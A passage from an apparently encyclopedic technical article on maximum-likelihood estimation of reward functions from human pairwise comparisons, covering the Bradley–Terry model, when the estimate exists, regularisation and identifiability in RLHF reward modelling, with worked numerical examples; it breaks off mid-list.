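# Maximum-likelihood estimation of reward functions from preferences and demonstrations

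## Rewards, comparisons and likelihood

Maximum-likelihood estimation of a reward function is a statistical method for inferring what people value from what they choose. The analyst assumes a formula that turns rewards into choice probabilities, then selects, from a fixed set of candidate reward functions, the one that makes the recorded choices most probable. Engineers then train a robot controller or a language model to act in ways that score highly under the estimated reward. The method is useful mainly when nobody can write the reward down by hand. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg.

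The statistical methods are ninety years older than this use of them. In the late 1920s the psychologist Louis Thurstone worked out how to scale handwriting specimens and children's drawings from judgements of which was better, and the mathematician Ernst Zermelo rated chess players from tournament results. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) recounts how Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered Zermelo's model in 1952 and it came to be named after them. Christiano and colleagues scaled the model up to deep neural networks, and their agents learned most of a set of Atari and simulated-robot tasks from between fifteen minutes and five hours of human feedback. Developers of language models adopted the method under the name reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025)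 treats a Bradley–Terry fit as the canonical reward model.

### States, actions and two kinds of data

A state $x$ is the situation in which an agent makes a choice, and an action $a$ is what the agent does there. For a language model, the state is the prompt and the action is the whole response. A policy $\pi(a \mid x)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. A reward function $r(x,a)$ assigns a number to each action in each state, with higher numbers for better actions, and $r^*$ denotes the true reward, which is assumed to drive people's choices. Much of the theory treats prompts as independent draws from a distribution $\rho$, with one response to each. This setting is called a contextual bandit. Where actions change later states, as they do for a robot, people judge trajectories, which are sequences $\tau = (x_0, a_0, x_1, a_1, \dots)$ whose reward is the sum of the rewards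 at each step.

A pairwise comparison records which of two options somebody preferred. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) takes an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on language models. Asked who the South African president is, one model answers "Jacob Zuma", while another names Cyril Ramaphosa and suggests checking a recent source. The annotator prefers the second answer. The data contain this ranking but no score for either answer. Christiano and colleagues showed people pairs of video clips, each lasting one to two seconds, and the average judgement took three to five seconds.

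A demonstration is a record of someone doing the task, such as a model answer written by hand or a route driven by an expert. It is also evidence about reward, because people who care about a reward tend to act to get it. Calculating its likelihood requires a model of how people choose among everything they could have done. Demonstrations take a lot of work to produce, and Liu and colleagues point out that comparing two answers is often much easier than writing an ideal one from scratch. For some tasks, nobody can give a demonstration at all. For example, a person can recognise a good backflip by a robot with many joints and a non-human body without being able to steer the robot through one.

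### The Bradley–Terry model

To learn from comparisons one needs a rule for how often the better option wins. The Bradley–Terry model is

$$P(a \succ b \mid x) = \frac{e^{r^*(x,a)}}{e^{r^*(x,a)} + e^{r^*(x,b)}} = \sigma\big(r^*(x,a) - r^*(x,b)\big), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}},$$

where $a \succ b$ means that the judge prefers $a$ to $b$ and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Equal rewards give an even chance. A reward difference of 1 gives the better option a 73% chance of winning, and a difference of 3 gives it 95%. Only the difference enters, so adding the same constant to every reward for a prompt changes nothing.

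One derivation starts from a judge whose perception is noisy. On each occasion the judge perceives the utilities $U_a = r_a + \varepsilon_a$ and $U_b = r_b + \varepsilon_b$, where $r_a$ is short for $r^*(x,a)$, and picks the option with the larger one. Suppose the two errors are independent and follow the standard Gumbel distribution, $P(\varepsilon \le t) = \exp(-e^{-t})$, a single-peaked curve with a long right tail. Then $U_b$ falls below a level $t$ with probability $\exp(-e^{r_b - t})$, and $U_a$ has density $e^{r_a - t}\exp(-e^{r_a - t})$. Option $a$ wins whenever $U_b$ falls below $U_a$, so

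$$P(a \succ b) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} e^{r_a - t}\, \exp\!\big(-(e^{r_a} + e^{r_b})\, e^{-t}\big)\, dt .$$

Substituting $s = e^{-t}$ turns this into $\int_0^\infty e^{r_a} \exp(-(e^{r_a}+e^{r_b})s)\, ds$, which equals $e^{r_a}/(e^{r_a}+e^{r_b})$.

Hamilton and colleagues trace one justification for Gumbel noise to Thompson and Singh, who in 1967 described a sensation as the result of many small stimuli. If the strongest stimulus determines the sensation, extreme-value theory leads to the Gumbel distribution for most familiar kinds of stimulus, whereas if the average determines it, the noise is normal. According to the textbook chapter *Logit* (2009), Daniel McFadden later proved a converse, that logit choice probabilities imply extreme-value noise. The converse requires choices among more than two options, because with pairs alone, a mirror-image Gumbel distribution with its long tail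 on the left produces exactly the same logistic curve. A good fit to pairwise data is therefore weak evidence for any particular account of the judge's mental process.

The logistic function is one possible link function. More generally, $P(a \succ b \mid x) = \Phi(r^*(x,a) - r^*(x,b))$ for some increasing $\Phi$ with $\Phi(-u) = 1 - \Phi(u)$. Some theoretical work, such as *Thompson Sampling in Online RLHF with General Function Approximation* (2025), allows a general $\Phi$. The main alternative to the logistic function is the normal distribution function, which comes from Thurstone's *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927). In Thurstone's model, each item evokes an impression that fluctuates, and the psychological scale is spaced so that the fluctuations are normal. In the simplest version, Case V, the fluctuations are equally large for every item.

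Hamilton and colleagues report that the Bradley–Terry and Thurstone models usually fit data about equally well. Suppose $a$ beats $b$ 70% of the time and $b$ beats $c$ 70% of the time. Under Bradley–Terry the odds multiply, so $a$ beats $c$ with odds of 49 to 9, or 84.5% of the time, compared with 85.3% under Thurstone's Case V. This difference is too small to detect in most datasets. With five options, each beating the next 70% of the time, the weakest beats the strongest 3.3% of the time under Bradley–Terry and 1.8% under Thurstone. The choice of link function therefore matters for options that are far apart, where upsets are rare and data are sparse.

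### The likelihood and its maximiser

Take $n$ comparisons $(x_i, a_i, b_i, y_i)$, with $y_i = 1$ if the judge preferred $a_i$ and $y_i = 0$ if the judge preferred $b_i$. Assume that the judgements are independent once the pairs are fixed. The probability of the whole dataset under a candidate reward $r$ is then a product of $n$ terms, and its logarithm is

$$\ell_n(r) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \Big[ y_i \log \sigma\big(r(x_i,a_i) - r(x_i,b_i)\big) + (1-y_i) \log \sigma\big(r(x_i,b_i) - r(x_i,a_i)\big) \Big].$$

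Write $\mathcal{R}$ for the reward class, the set of candidates. The maximum-likelihood estimate is any member of the class that makes this sum largest:

$$\hat r \in \arg\max_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \ell_n(r).$$

With the sign reversed, $\ell_n$ is the cross-entropy loss used to train classifiers. Fitting a reward model therefore means training a classifier to predict which option a person will prefer, using only the difference between the two options' scores. For trajectories, each score is a sum of rewards instead of a single reward. Christiano and colleagues also allowed ties, counting each as half a win for each side.

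The smallest example has one prompt and two responses, the first of which wins 70 of 100 comparisons. The only unknown is the reward difference $\Delta$, and

$$\ell(\Delta) = 70 \log \sigma(\Delta) + 30 \log(1 - \sigma(\Delta)).$$

The derivative is $70 - 100\,\sigma(\Delta)$. It vanishes where $\sigma(\Delta) = 0.7$, which gives $\hat\Delta = \ln(7/3) \approx 0.85$.

| Candidate $\Delta$ | Predicted win rate | Log-likelihood |
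|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | −69.31 |
| 0.5 | 62.2% | −62.41 |
| 0.85 | 70.0% | −61.09 |
| 1 | 73.1% | −61.33 |
| 2 | 88.1% | −72.69 |

The fitted model reproduces the observed win rate exactly because it has one free parameter and one frequency to match. The likelihood has a fairly flat peak, with the data only about 27% more probable under a reward difference of 0.85 than under a difference of 1. The hundred comparisons rule out differences of 0 (indifference) and 2, but many values in between remain plausible. If the first response had won all 100, no finite difference would have maximised the likelihood.

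The value 0.85 also depends on the logistic link, and readers can interpret an estimated reward only if they know which link function the model uses. Under Thurstone's Case V, the same 70 wins give a difference of 0.74, measured in standard deviations of a single option's noise.

### Why the class is restricted

With two responses, we didn't need to restrict anything, but a prompt with 1,000 possible responses has 499,500 pairs, each with its own win probability. The Bradley–Terry model replaces the $n(n-1)/2$ free probabilities among $n$ options with $n-1$ free rewards. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses this count to explain both the model's parsimony and its rigidity. The model still leaves 999 unknowns for a single prompt. A language model can produce far more than 1,000 responses, to prompts that nobody has typed yet, while the contractors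 in the experiments of Christiano and colleagues made a few hundred to a few thousand comparisons per task.

If every response has its own free reward, a response that nobody compared does not appear in $\ell_n$, and any value for its reward fits equally well, however much data there is on other responses. Estimating its reward requires an assumption about how the rewards of different responses are related. Suppose the reward is $\theta\,\phi(x,a)$, where $\phi$ is a measured feature, and that in the 70-of-100 example the winner has $\phi = 1$ and the loser $\phi = 0$. Then $\hat\theta = 0.85$. A third response with $\phi = 0.5$, never shown to any judge, gets an estimated reward of 0.42 above the loser and a predicted 60% chance of beating it. That prediction follows from the choice of reward class, so it is only as good as the assumption that the reward is linear in $\phi$.

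The most studied restriction is the general linear form, $r_\theta(x,a) = \theta^\top \phi(x,a)$, where $\phi$ is a known feature vector and $\theta$ contains $d$ unknown weights. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, think of $\phi$ as a pre-trained language model with its last layer removed. In that case, $d$ is 768 for the small version of GPT-2 and 12,288 for GPT-3, by Liu and colleagues' figures. Logistic regression on feature differences gives the estimate of $\theta$. Zhu and colleagues also assume that $\|\theta\|_2 \le B$ and $\|\phi\|_2 \le L$, so no reward difference can exceed $2LB$ and every choice probability stays away from 0 and 1.

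Other analyses, including *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) and *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), assume that $\mathcal{R}$ is finite. This assumption keeps proofs short but doesn't reflect how reward models are trained in practice. Wu and colleagues' bound depends on the number of functions in $\mathcal{R}$ only through its logarithm, and a fine enough finite grid of functions can approximate an infinite class.

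Smoothness is a weaker assumption. It means roughly that similar inputs have similar rewards, and a parameter $\beta$ counts how many derivatives are well behaved. Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, assume that the true reward is smooth and search for it among neural networks of a given depth and width. Their set-up is closer to practice, where engineers replace the output layer of a pre-trained language model with one that outputs a single number and adjust all the weights, so the features also change during fitting.

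### Realizability, consistency and regret

Realizability is the assumption that $r^* \in \mathcal{R}$, and it is hard to check. If the true difference in the two-response example is 0.85 and the class contains only 0, 0.5, 1 and 2, the estimate converges to 1 as comparisons accumulate. A larger class is more likely to contain $r^*$ but takes more data to search, so the restrictions above are compromises.

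An estimator is consistent if $\hat r$ converges to $r^*$ as $n$ grows, up to changes such as a constant shift that leave every choice probability as it was. Consistency is a statement about the reward function. People who train a policy care about something else, namely how much true reward the policy gives up. For a policy $\pi$ that picks one action in each state, this is the regret

$$\mathrm{Reg}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \rho}\big[ r^*(x, \pi^*(x)) - r^*(x, \pi(x)) \big], \qquad \pi^*(x) \in \arg\max_a r^*(x,a).$$

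When a learner collects comparisons over $T$ rounds and updates its policy each time, its cumulative regret is the sum of the $T$ regrets. Wu and colleagues use a variant common in work on language models, in which a policy's value is its expected reward minus a penalty for deviating from a reference policy. The best policy under that objective randomises among responses, and regret is the difference between that policy's value and the value of the learner's policy.

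A policy can have low regret even when the estimated reward is inaccurate. If the true reward difference between two responses is 0.85 and the estimate is 3, the greedy policy, which maximises the estimated reward, still picks the better response and has zero regret. A converging estimate also does not guarantee low regret. Convergence may hold only on average over the comparisons people made, while the greedy policy may choose a response they hardly ever compared and whose reward is badly overestimated. Zhu and colleagues constructed a problem with four actions in which the greedy policy's expected regret is at least 0.1 for every sample size above one.

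## Computing the estimate and when it exists

When the reward is linear in known features, $r_\theta(x,a) = \theta^\top \phi(x,a)$, any standard statistics package can compute the estimate. Write $z_i$ for the difference between the two options' features in comparison $i$:

$$z_i = \phi(x_i,a_i) - \phi(x_i,b_i), \qquad P(y_i = 1) = \sigma(\theta^\top z_i).$$

This is logistic regression with $z_i$ as the covariates and no intercept. An intercept would measure a tendency to favour whichever option comes first. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* (Butler and Whelan, 2000) uses such a term for home advantage in sport.

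The same form covers the case where every option has its own free reward parameter. Fang and colleagues point out that the covariate vector then has a 1 in the first option's position, a −1 in the second's and 0 everywhere else.

### Gradient, Hessian and convexity

The average negative log-likelihood is

$$L_n(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \Big[\log\big(1 + e^{\theta^\top z_i}\big) - y_i\, \theta^\top z_i\Big],$$

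and differentiating it twice gives

$$\nabla L_n(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \big(\sigma(\theta^\top z_i) - y_i\big)\, z_i, \qquad \nabla^2 L_n(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \sigma'(\theta^\top z_i)\, z_i z_i^\top ,$$

where $\sigma'(u) = \sigma(u)(1-\sigma(u))$. The gradient adds up the prediction errors, each multiplied by its feature difference, and at the minimum they cancel. With a free reward for each option, this means that every option's expected number of wins under the fitted model equals the number it actually won.

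For any direction $v$, the curvature of the loss is $v^\top \nabla^2 L_n(\theta)\, v = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \sigma'(\theta^\top z_i)(v^\top z_i)^2$, which is never negative. The loss is therefore convex, and every local minimum is a global minimum. If the feature differences span all $d$ dimensions, the curvature is strictly positive and there is at most one minimiser. But the factor $\sigma'$ falls from 0.25 at a reward difference of 0 to 0.105 at 2 and 0.0066 at 5, so the loss flattens as the predicted probabilities approach 0 or 1. For some datasets it keeps decreasing without reaching a minimum.

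### A worked example

Suppose A beats B in 8 of 10 comparisons, B beats C in 7 of 10, and nobody compares A with C. If each item has its own free reward parameter, the model has two unknown reward differences and two observed frequencies, so it fits the data exactly. The estimates are $\hat r_A - \hat r_B = \ln 4 \approx 1.39$ and $\hat r_B - \hat r_C = \ln(7/3) \approx 0.85$. Their sum is $\ln(28/3)$, so the model predicts that A beats C with probability $28/31 \approx 0.90$.

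Suppose the reward is $\theta\phi$, with a single feature $\phi$ equal to 2 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C. Both kinds of comparison have a feature difference of 1, so we can pool them into 15 wins in 20 comparisons. The gradient vanishes where $\sigma(\theta) = 0.75$, which gives $\hat\theta = \ln 3 \approx 1.10$. The feature difference between A and C is 2, so the odds that A wins are 9 to 1 and the predicted probability is again 0.90. The data are only 14% more probable under the model with free rewards than under the single-parameter model, so twenty comparisons give little reason to prefer the larger model.

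Newton's method, which repeatedly subtracts the gradient divided by the curvature, solves the one-feature problem almost at once. Starting from 0, it gives 1, then 1.0963, then 1.0986, which is $\ln 3$ to four decimals. For free rewards there is also an older algorithm, which Lester Ford described in 1957. With $\pi_i = e^{r_i}$, it repeats the update

$$\pi_i \leftarrow \frac{\text{wins of } i}{\sum_j n_{ij}/(\pi_i + \pi_j)},$$

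where $n_{ij}$ is the number of comparisons between $i$ and $j$. Butler and Whelan describe it as reliable and easy to program but generally slow. In the example, starting from equal values, two rounds bring the ratio $\pi_A/\pi_B$ to 2.4, still well short of its final value of 4.

### What a neural network loses

When the reward is a neural network, let $u_i(\theta)$ be the difference between its scores for the two options. The gradient keeps its form, with $\nabla u_i$ in place of $z_i$, but the Hessian gains a second sum:

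$$\nabla^2 L_n = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \sigma'(u_i)\, \nabla u_i \nabla u_i^\top + \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \big(\sigma(u_i) - y_i\big)\, \nabla^2 u_i .$$

The second sum can have either sign. The loss is still convex in the scores but no longer convex in the weights.

Replacing $\theta$ in the one-feature example with a product $w_1 w_2$ gives a two-weight network that shows the effect. Every pair of weights whose product is $\ln 3$ fits equally well, so the best weights are not unique even though the best reward is. The gradient is also zero at $w_1 = w_2 = 0$, a saddle point where the model predicts even odds for every comparison, so gradient descent that starts exactly there never moves. In a large network, two training runs can end with different rewards, with no guarantee that either maximizes the likelihood. Zhu and colleagues avoid the difficulty by keeping the features fixed. They acknowledge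 that this is a simplification, since the developers of InstructGPT, OpenAI's early instruction-following model, could train the features as well.

### When one option never loses

If A wins all 10 comparisons with B in the example, the likelihood of those results is $\sigma(\Delta)^{10}$, where $\Delta = r_A - r_B$. Its logarithm is −1.27 at $\Delta = 2$, −0.07 at 5 and −0.0005 at 10. It keeps rising toward zero as $\Delta$ grows but never reaches it, so no finite $\Delta$ maximises the likelihood. The one-feature model, which now has 17 wins in 20 comparisons, still has a finite estimate, $\hat\theta = \ln(17/3) \approx 1.73$. The three wins of C over B keep $\theta$ finite, and the linearity assumption applies that evidence to A and B as well.

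Software does not always warn the user when the estimate is infinite. Kosmidis and Firth (2018), in *Jeffreys-prior penalty, finiteness and shrinkage in binomial-response generalized linear models*, fitted a Bradley–Terry model to the first 262 games of the 2014–15 NBA basketball season, when the Philadelphia 76ers had lost all 17 of their games. The standard routine in the statistical language R estimated the 76ers' strength relative to the San Antonio Spurs as −19.24, with a standard error of 844.97, and gave no error message. Both the estimate and its standard error are actually infinite, and the finite values reported depend on when the algorithm stopped. Taken at face value, they would imply no significant difference between a team with no wins in 17 games and a team with 13 wins.

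### Ford's condition

The comparisons form a directed graph, with an arrow from $i$ to $j$ whenever $i$ has beaten $j$ at least once. Ford proved that, once a constraint has removed the constant shift, a finite and unique estimate exists exactly when this graph is strongly connected, meaning that a path of arrows leads from every option to every other. Equivalently, however the options are split into two groups, each group has at least one win over the other. Zermelo had already proved this in 1929, according to *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (Bong and Rinaldo, 2021). *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) gives the same condition for every linear constraint that rules out the shift.

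To prove this, suppose one group of options won every comparison against the rest. Adding a constant $t > 0$ to that group's rewards makes each of those wins more probable and leaves the other probabilities unchanged, so the likelihood has no finite maximum. (If there were no comparisons between the groups, the likelihood doesn't change and the maximiser is not unique.) Conversely, suppose the graph is strongly connected, and move the rewards along any direction $v$ that is not a common shift. A chain of wins leads from the option with the smallest $v$ to the option with the largest, so some option on the chain beat one with a larger $v$. The probability of that win falls to zero along $v$, so the log-likelihood falls to minus infinity. A concave function that falls to minus infinity in every such direction has a finite maximum, and strict concavity makes the maximum unique up to a common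 shift.

In the original example the arrows run both ways between A and B and between B and C, so the condition holds. After ten straight wins for A, no arrow enters A. Butler and Whelan show that the fitted probability of one option beating another depends on the chains of wins between them. It lies strictly between 0 and 1 if chains run both ways, equals 1 if they run only from the first option to the second, and is undetermined if there is no chain in either direction. The model therefore gives A a 100% chance of beating C, even though the two never met. Butler and Whelan recommend tracing the chains first, which takes time proportional to the cube of the number of options, and then fitting the remaining rewards without the games whose outcomes have fitted probability 0 or 1.

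### Separation with general features

For general features the win–loss graph is not enough, because one comparison can carry information about options that were not in it. Let $w_i$ be the winner's features minus the loser's. Kosmidis and Firth recount a classification that Albert and Anderson published in 1984:

- Complete separation means that some vector $\gamma$ has $\gamma^\top w_i > 0$ for every comparison, so a single reward function ranks every winner above its loser.
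- Quasi-complete separation means that the best one can do is $\gamma^\top w_i \ge 0$, with some ties.
- Overlap means that every nonzero $\gamma$ ranks at least one loser above its winner.

If the feature differences span all dimensions, the estimate is finite exactly when the data overlap. The argument is the same as for Ford's condition, with $\gamma$ as the direction in which the estimate diverges when there is no overlap. In the one-feature model, each $w_i$ is 1 or −1, so one comparison that goes against the others is enough for overlap. A linear program can check for overlap in higher dimensions.

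The data are usually separable when features outnumber comparisons. If the vectors $w_1, \dots, w_n$ are linearly independent, the equations $\gamma^\top w_i = 1$ have a solution, which separates the data whatever the judges answered. For example, with the 12,288 features of GPT-3, a dataset of 12,000 comparisons with linearly independent differences has no finite maximum-likelihood estimate.

The same thing happens in neural networks. Once a reward model ranks every training pair correctly, multiplying its last-layer weights by a constant above 1 raises the likelihood. The scale of the learned reward therefore depends on when training stopped and on any penalty for large weights.

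### Bounds, penalties and priors

The simplest remedy is a norm bound like the one Zhu and colleagues assume. The estimate then always exists, the problem stays convex, and the slope of the link function cannot fall below a positive minimum, the curvature constant. For the logistic link, this constant is 0.045 if reward differences may reach 3 and 0.0066 if they may reach 5. However, someone has to choose the bound. When the data are separable, the estimate lies at the bound, so ten straight wins give a difference of 3 under a bound of 3 and 5 under a bound of 5. Bong and Rinaldo consider it unrealistic in many settings to assume that the analyst knows a suitable bound in advance.

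A ridge penalty subtracts $\frac{\lambda}{2}\Delta^2$ from the log-likelihood. The estimate then solves $10(1 - \sigma(\Delta)) = \lambda\Delta$, which has a finite solution for every $\lambda > 0$. This estimate is also the peak of the posterior distribution under a normal prior on $\Delta$ with mean 0 and variance $1/\lambda$, so choosing $\lambda$ amounts to choosing how large we expect reward differences to be.

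In 1993, David Firth proposed a penalty that needs no tuning. It adds half the logarithm of the determinant of the information matrix to the log-likelihood. For logistic regression, that matrix is $n\nabla^2 L_n(\theta)$. The penalty corresponds to Harold Jeffreys's standard default prior. In the example with free rewards, the matrix is diagonal in the two differences, and the penalty for $\Delta$ is $\frac12\log\sigma(\Delta) + \frac12\log(1-\sigma(\Delta))$ plus a constant. This amounts to adding half a win and half a loss to the record, so 10 wins in 10 become 10.5 in 11 and the estimate is $\ln 21 \approx 3.04$. The effect on less extreme records is small. For B against C, the estimated difference falls from 0.85 to 0.76.

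| Method, with A winning 10 of 10 | Estimated $r_A - r_B$ | Predicted chance that A beats B |
|---|---|---|
| Free rewards, no remedy | infinite | 100% |
| Difference at most 3 | 3.00 | 95.3% |
| Difference at most 5 | 5.00 | 99.3% |
| Ridge, $\lambda = 1$ | 1.63 | 83.7% |
| Ridge, $\lambda = 0.1$ | 3.36 | 96.6% |
| Firth penalty | 3.04 | 95.5% |
| One feature, no penalty | 1.73 | 85.0% |

Every method ranks A above B, so the greedy policy is the same in each case. The size of the difference matters in some settings, such as when there is a penalty for leaving a reference policy. The ten comparisons set only a rough lower limit on that size, and how far the estimate lies above the limit depends on the method. *Error Bounds for Statistical Estimators in BTL Model* (Li and Xu, 2026) makes the general point that a finite estimate does not prove the data are informative. Along a direction of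 separation, the estimate depends largely on the strength of the regulariser. An analyst with a prior can at least report the whole posterior distribution instead of its peak. Under a vague prior, the posterior has a long upper tail, which shows how weakly the data constrain large differences.

Kosmidis and Firth proved that the Firth penalty gives finite estimates whenever the feature differences span all dimensions, and that it pulls the fitted probabilities toward one half. However, Li and Xu note that the penalised loss is generally not convex, although it is in this example. Finite estimates also have finite standard errors, and Kosmidis and Firth show that the usual confidence intervals must then miss the true parameters if these are extreme enough.

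### How many comparisons are enough

Ford's condition and overlap depend on the answers, so before collecting the data one can only estimate how likely they are to hold. Suppose A truly beats B 80% of the time and B truly beats C 70% of the time. With ten comparisons per pair, the chance that one item wins every comparison in at least one pair, leaving the free rewards without a finite estimate, is about 13%. Thirty comparisons per pair reduce it to about 0.1%. With ten comparisons per pair, the one-feature model has no finite estimate only if all twenty results go the same way, which has a probability of 0.3%.

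Bong and Rinaldo give a general guarantee for free rewards. For $m$ options and $n$ comparisons, let $\lambda_2$ be the smallest eigenvalue of the expected Hessian at the true rewards, excluding the zero eigenvalue that comes from adding a constant to every reward. If $\lambda_2 \ge 2\log m / n$, Ford's condition fails with probability at most $2/\sqrt{m}$. This bound is 2% for 10,000 options and uninformative for four or fewer. Lopsided pairs add little to $\lambda_2$ because $\sigma'$ is small for them.

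A unique finite estimate can exist even when each option is compared with only a vanishing fraction of the others. *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs* (Han, Luo and Xu, 2026) studies designs that include each pair of the $m$ options independently with probability at least $p$. If the true rewards stay within a fixed range and $mp$ grows faster than $(\log m)^2$, a unique finite estimate exists with probability tending to one.

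Li and Xu extend this kind of guarantee to rewards that are linear in features, for any fixed list of comparisons. They assume that the model is correct, that the answers are independent, that the feature differences span all $d$ dimensions, and that the true odds in every comparison lie between $1/M$ and $M$. The list itself enters through a number called the coherence level,

$$\mu = \max_i \frac{1}{d}\, z_i^\top W^{-1} z_i, \qquad W = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n z_i z_i^\top .$$

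$\mu$ equals 1 when the comparisons cover all directions evenly and is large when only a few comparisons cover some direction. In the running example with free rewards, ten comparisons of each pair give $\mu = 1$. One comparison of A with B and nineteen of B with C give $\mu = 10$, and no finite estimate exists because a single comparison is always one-sided.

The theorem states that if

$$n \ge C\, M^3 \mu\, d^{3/2} (\log m)^3$$

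for a suitable constant $C$, the unconstrained maximum-likelihood estimate exists and is unique with probability at least $1 - m^{-c}$, where $c > 1$ is another constant. Nobody has to specify a bound on the parameters to compute the estimate. The theorem describes how the requirement grows and gives no usable sample size, since $C$ is unspecified and the other factors are large. For $d = 12{,}288$, the factor $d^{3/2}$ alone is about 1.4 million. If log-odds can reach 3, $M^3$ is about 8,100.

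The proof is difficult because the loss flattens far from the true parameter $\theta^*$, so positive curvature at $\theta^*$ guarantees nothing there. Li and Xu first show that a minimiser lies near $\theta^*$. They expand the equation $\nabla L_n(\theta) = 0$ around $\theta^*$, which splits the estimation error into a random term linear in the noise, a known second-order bias and a remainder $h$. The equation then becomes $h = \Phi(h)$. With high probability, $\Phi$ maps a small, closed, convex set into itself, so Brouwer's fixed-point theorem gives a solution in that set. The gradient is zero at the corresponding $\theta$, which is therefore the unique global minimiser by strict convexity.

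The second step uses the inequality $\sigma'(u+t) \ge e^{-|t|}\sigma'(u)$. Near $\theta^*$, the log-odds of each comparison on the list differ from their true values by at most $\frac12$, so the curvature is at least $e^{-1/2}$, or about 61%, of its value at $\theta^*$. Combined with the existence result, this lower bound on the curvature gives error bounds. The bound on predictive loss matches the best possible rate up to logarithmic factors and powers of $M$.

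In simulations with 3,000 trials per setting, the requirement was conservative. With 50 parameters and comparisons chosen to be as informative as possible, the estimate usually did not exist below about 150 comparisons, but it nearly always existed by the time the number of comparisons reached $d^{3/2} \approx 354$. Its error came close to the Cramér–Rao bound, the classical benchmark for unbiased estimators, only from about 1,650 comparisons onward. The Firth estimate was more stable throughout and began to approach the bound beyond about 450 comparisons.

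A second test used a survey in which university employees chose between hypothetical flights that differed in price, carbon emissions, departure airport and whether they were non-stop. Li and Xu fitted a model with 24 parameters to the answers of 367 respondents, rescaled it so that no log-odds exceeded 3, and simulated new answers from it. The maximum-likelihood estimate almost never existed with 24 to 48 comparisons. It almost always existed with about 192, but its typical error was still well above the benchmark. Li and Xu recommend the Firth correction as the more reliable default for small samples with a fixed list of comparisons, although they know of no finite-sample error bounds for it in high dimensions.

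## What choices can reveal about a reward

More data reduces sampling error, but some differences between rewards never affect anyone's choices. Even with unlimited data, an analyst learns only the probability of each choice that was available to people, and two rewards that imply the same probabilities fit equally well. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) groups together all the rewards that would produce the same data. The ambiguity within a group is harmless for a given task if every reward in the group leads to the same answer.

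### The level of the reward

Judges usually compare two responses to the same prompt, so adding any function $c(x)$ of the prompt to the reward does not change any choice probability. Suppose a reward model scores an answer about cooking at 2 and an answer about tax law at 5. This does not mean the tax answer is better, because subtracting 4 from every score on the tax prompt would fit the data equally well. Adding $c(x)$ also leaves the best response to each prompt and the regret of every policy unchanged. But a rule such as "decline to answer if the best score is below zero" depends on $c(x)$, which comparisons within prompts cannot determine.

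According to Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, the maximum-likelihood reward becomes unique if the reward of one reference action is known. If responses are compared only with others to the same prompt, and each response's reward is a separate free parameter, uniqueness requires one reference response per prompt and a chain of comparisons linking it to every other response to that prompt. Analysts often just set each reference reward to zero, so scores on different prompts are comparable only if the reference responses are equally good.

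### Scale and noise

The Bradley–Terry model also fixes the amount of noise in people's judgements. With a noise scale $s$, the choice probability is $\sigma\big((r_a - r_b)/s\big)$, and multiplying both the rewards and $s$ by the same positive number does not change this probability. For example, a reward difference of 0.85 with $s=1$ and a difference of 8.5 with $s=10$ both give a 70% win rate. Li and Xu therefore fix $s$ instead of estimating it, so the estimated rewards are in units of judgement noise.

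The scale of the reward matters when a policy is penalized for departing from a reference policy $\pi_0$. Zeng and colleagues show that the best policy is then $\pi(a \mid x) \propto \pi_0(a \mid x)\, e^{r(x,a)/\beta}$, where $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty. A developer can compensate for an overall change of scale by tuning $\beta$, but no single $\beta$ can correct for noise that varies between prompts. If judges are twice as noisy on medical prompts, the fitted reward differences there are half as large as they should be relative to those on other prompts.

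Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, study a model in which each response has its own mean reward and its own normal noise. Comparisons alone cannot determine the level of the rewards or the joint scale of the means and noise. They prove that both are determined if we also know how often each response's perceived quality exceeds a low threshold and how often it exceeds a high one. The thresholds set the zero point and the unit. If they are 0 and 1, and a response exceeds them 84.1% and 69.1% of the time, then they lie 1 and 0.5 standard deviations below its mean, so the standard deviation is 2 and the mean is 2. In their experiments on real data, the labels came from other reward models or from language models acting as judges, so the estimates are on whatever scale those models used.

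### Features that are never contrasted

For a linear reward, each comparison depends on the weights only through $\theta^\top z_i$, where $z_i$ is the feature difference. Suppose a reward has one weight for accuracy, $\theta_1$, and one for length, $\theta_2$, and in every comparison one response is one unit more accurate and one unit longer. If that response wins 70% of the time, the data show only that $\theta_1 + \theta_2 \approx 0.85$. Judges might care only about accuracy or only about length. A response that is one unit more accurate but one unit shorter than another would win 70% of the time in the first case and 30% in the second.

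Analysts sometimes add linear constraints $A\theta = b$ to remove such ambiguity. Two weight vectors that satisfy the constraints differ by some $u$ with $Au = 0$, and they imply the same choices exactly when $u^\top z_i = 0$ for every comparison. The data therefore identify $\theta$ if and only if the rows of $A$ and the feature differences together span all $d$ dimensions. Li and Xu put this in terms of a matrix $V$ whose columns are a basis for the directions the constraints leave open. The vectors $V^\top z_i$ must span the reduced space, which is the same as saying that $V^\top W V$ is positive definite, with $W$ the average of $z_i z_i^\top$. (A finite sample can still be separated, in which case the estimate is infinite.)

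The usual constraint in ranking is that the parameters sum to zero. It is enough when each option has its own free reward and the comparisons connect all the options, because a common shift is then the only open direction. For general features it can fail in three ways:

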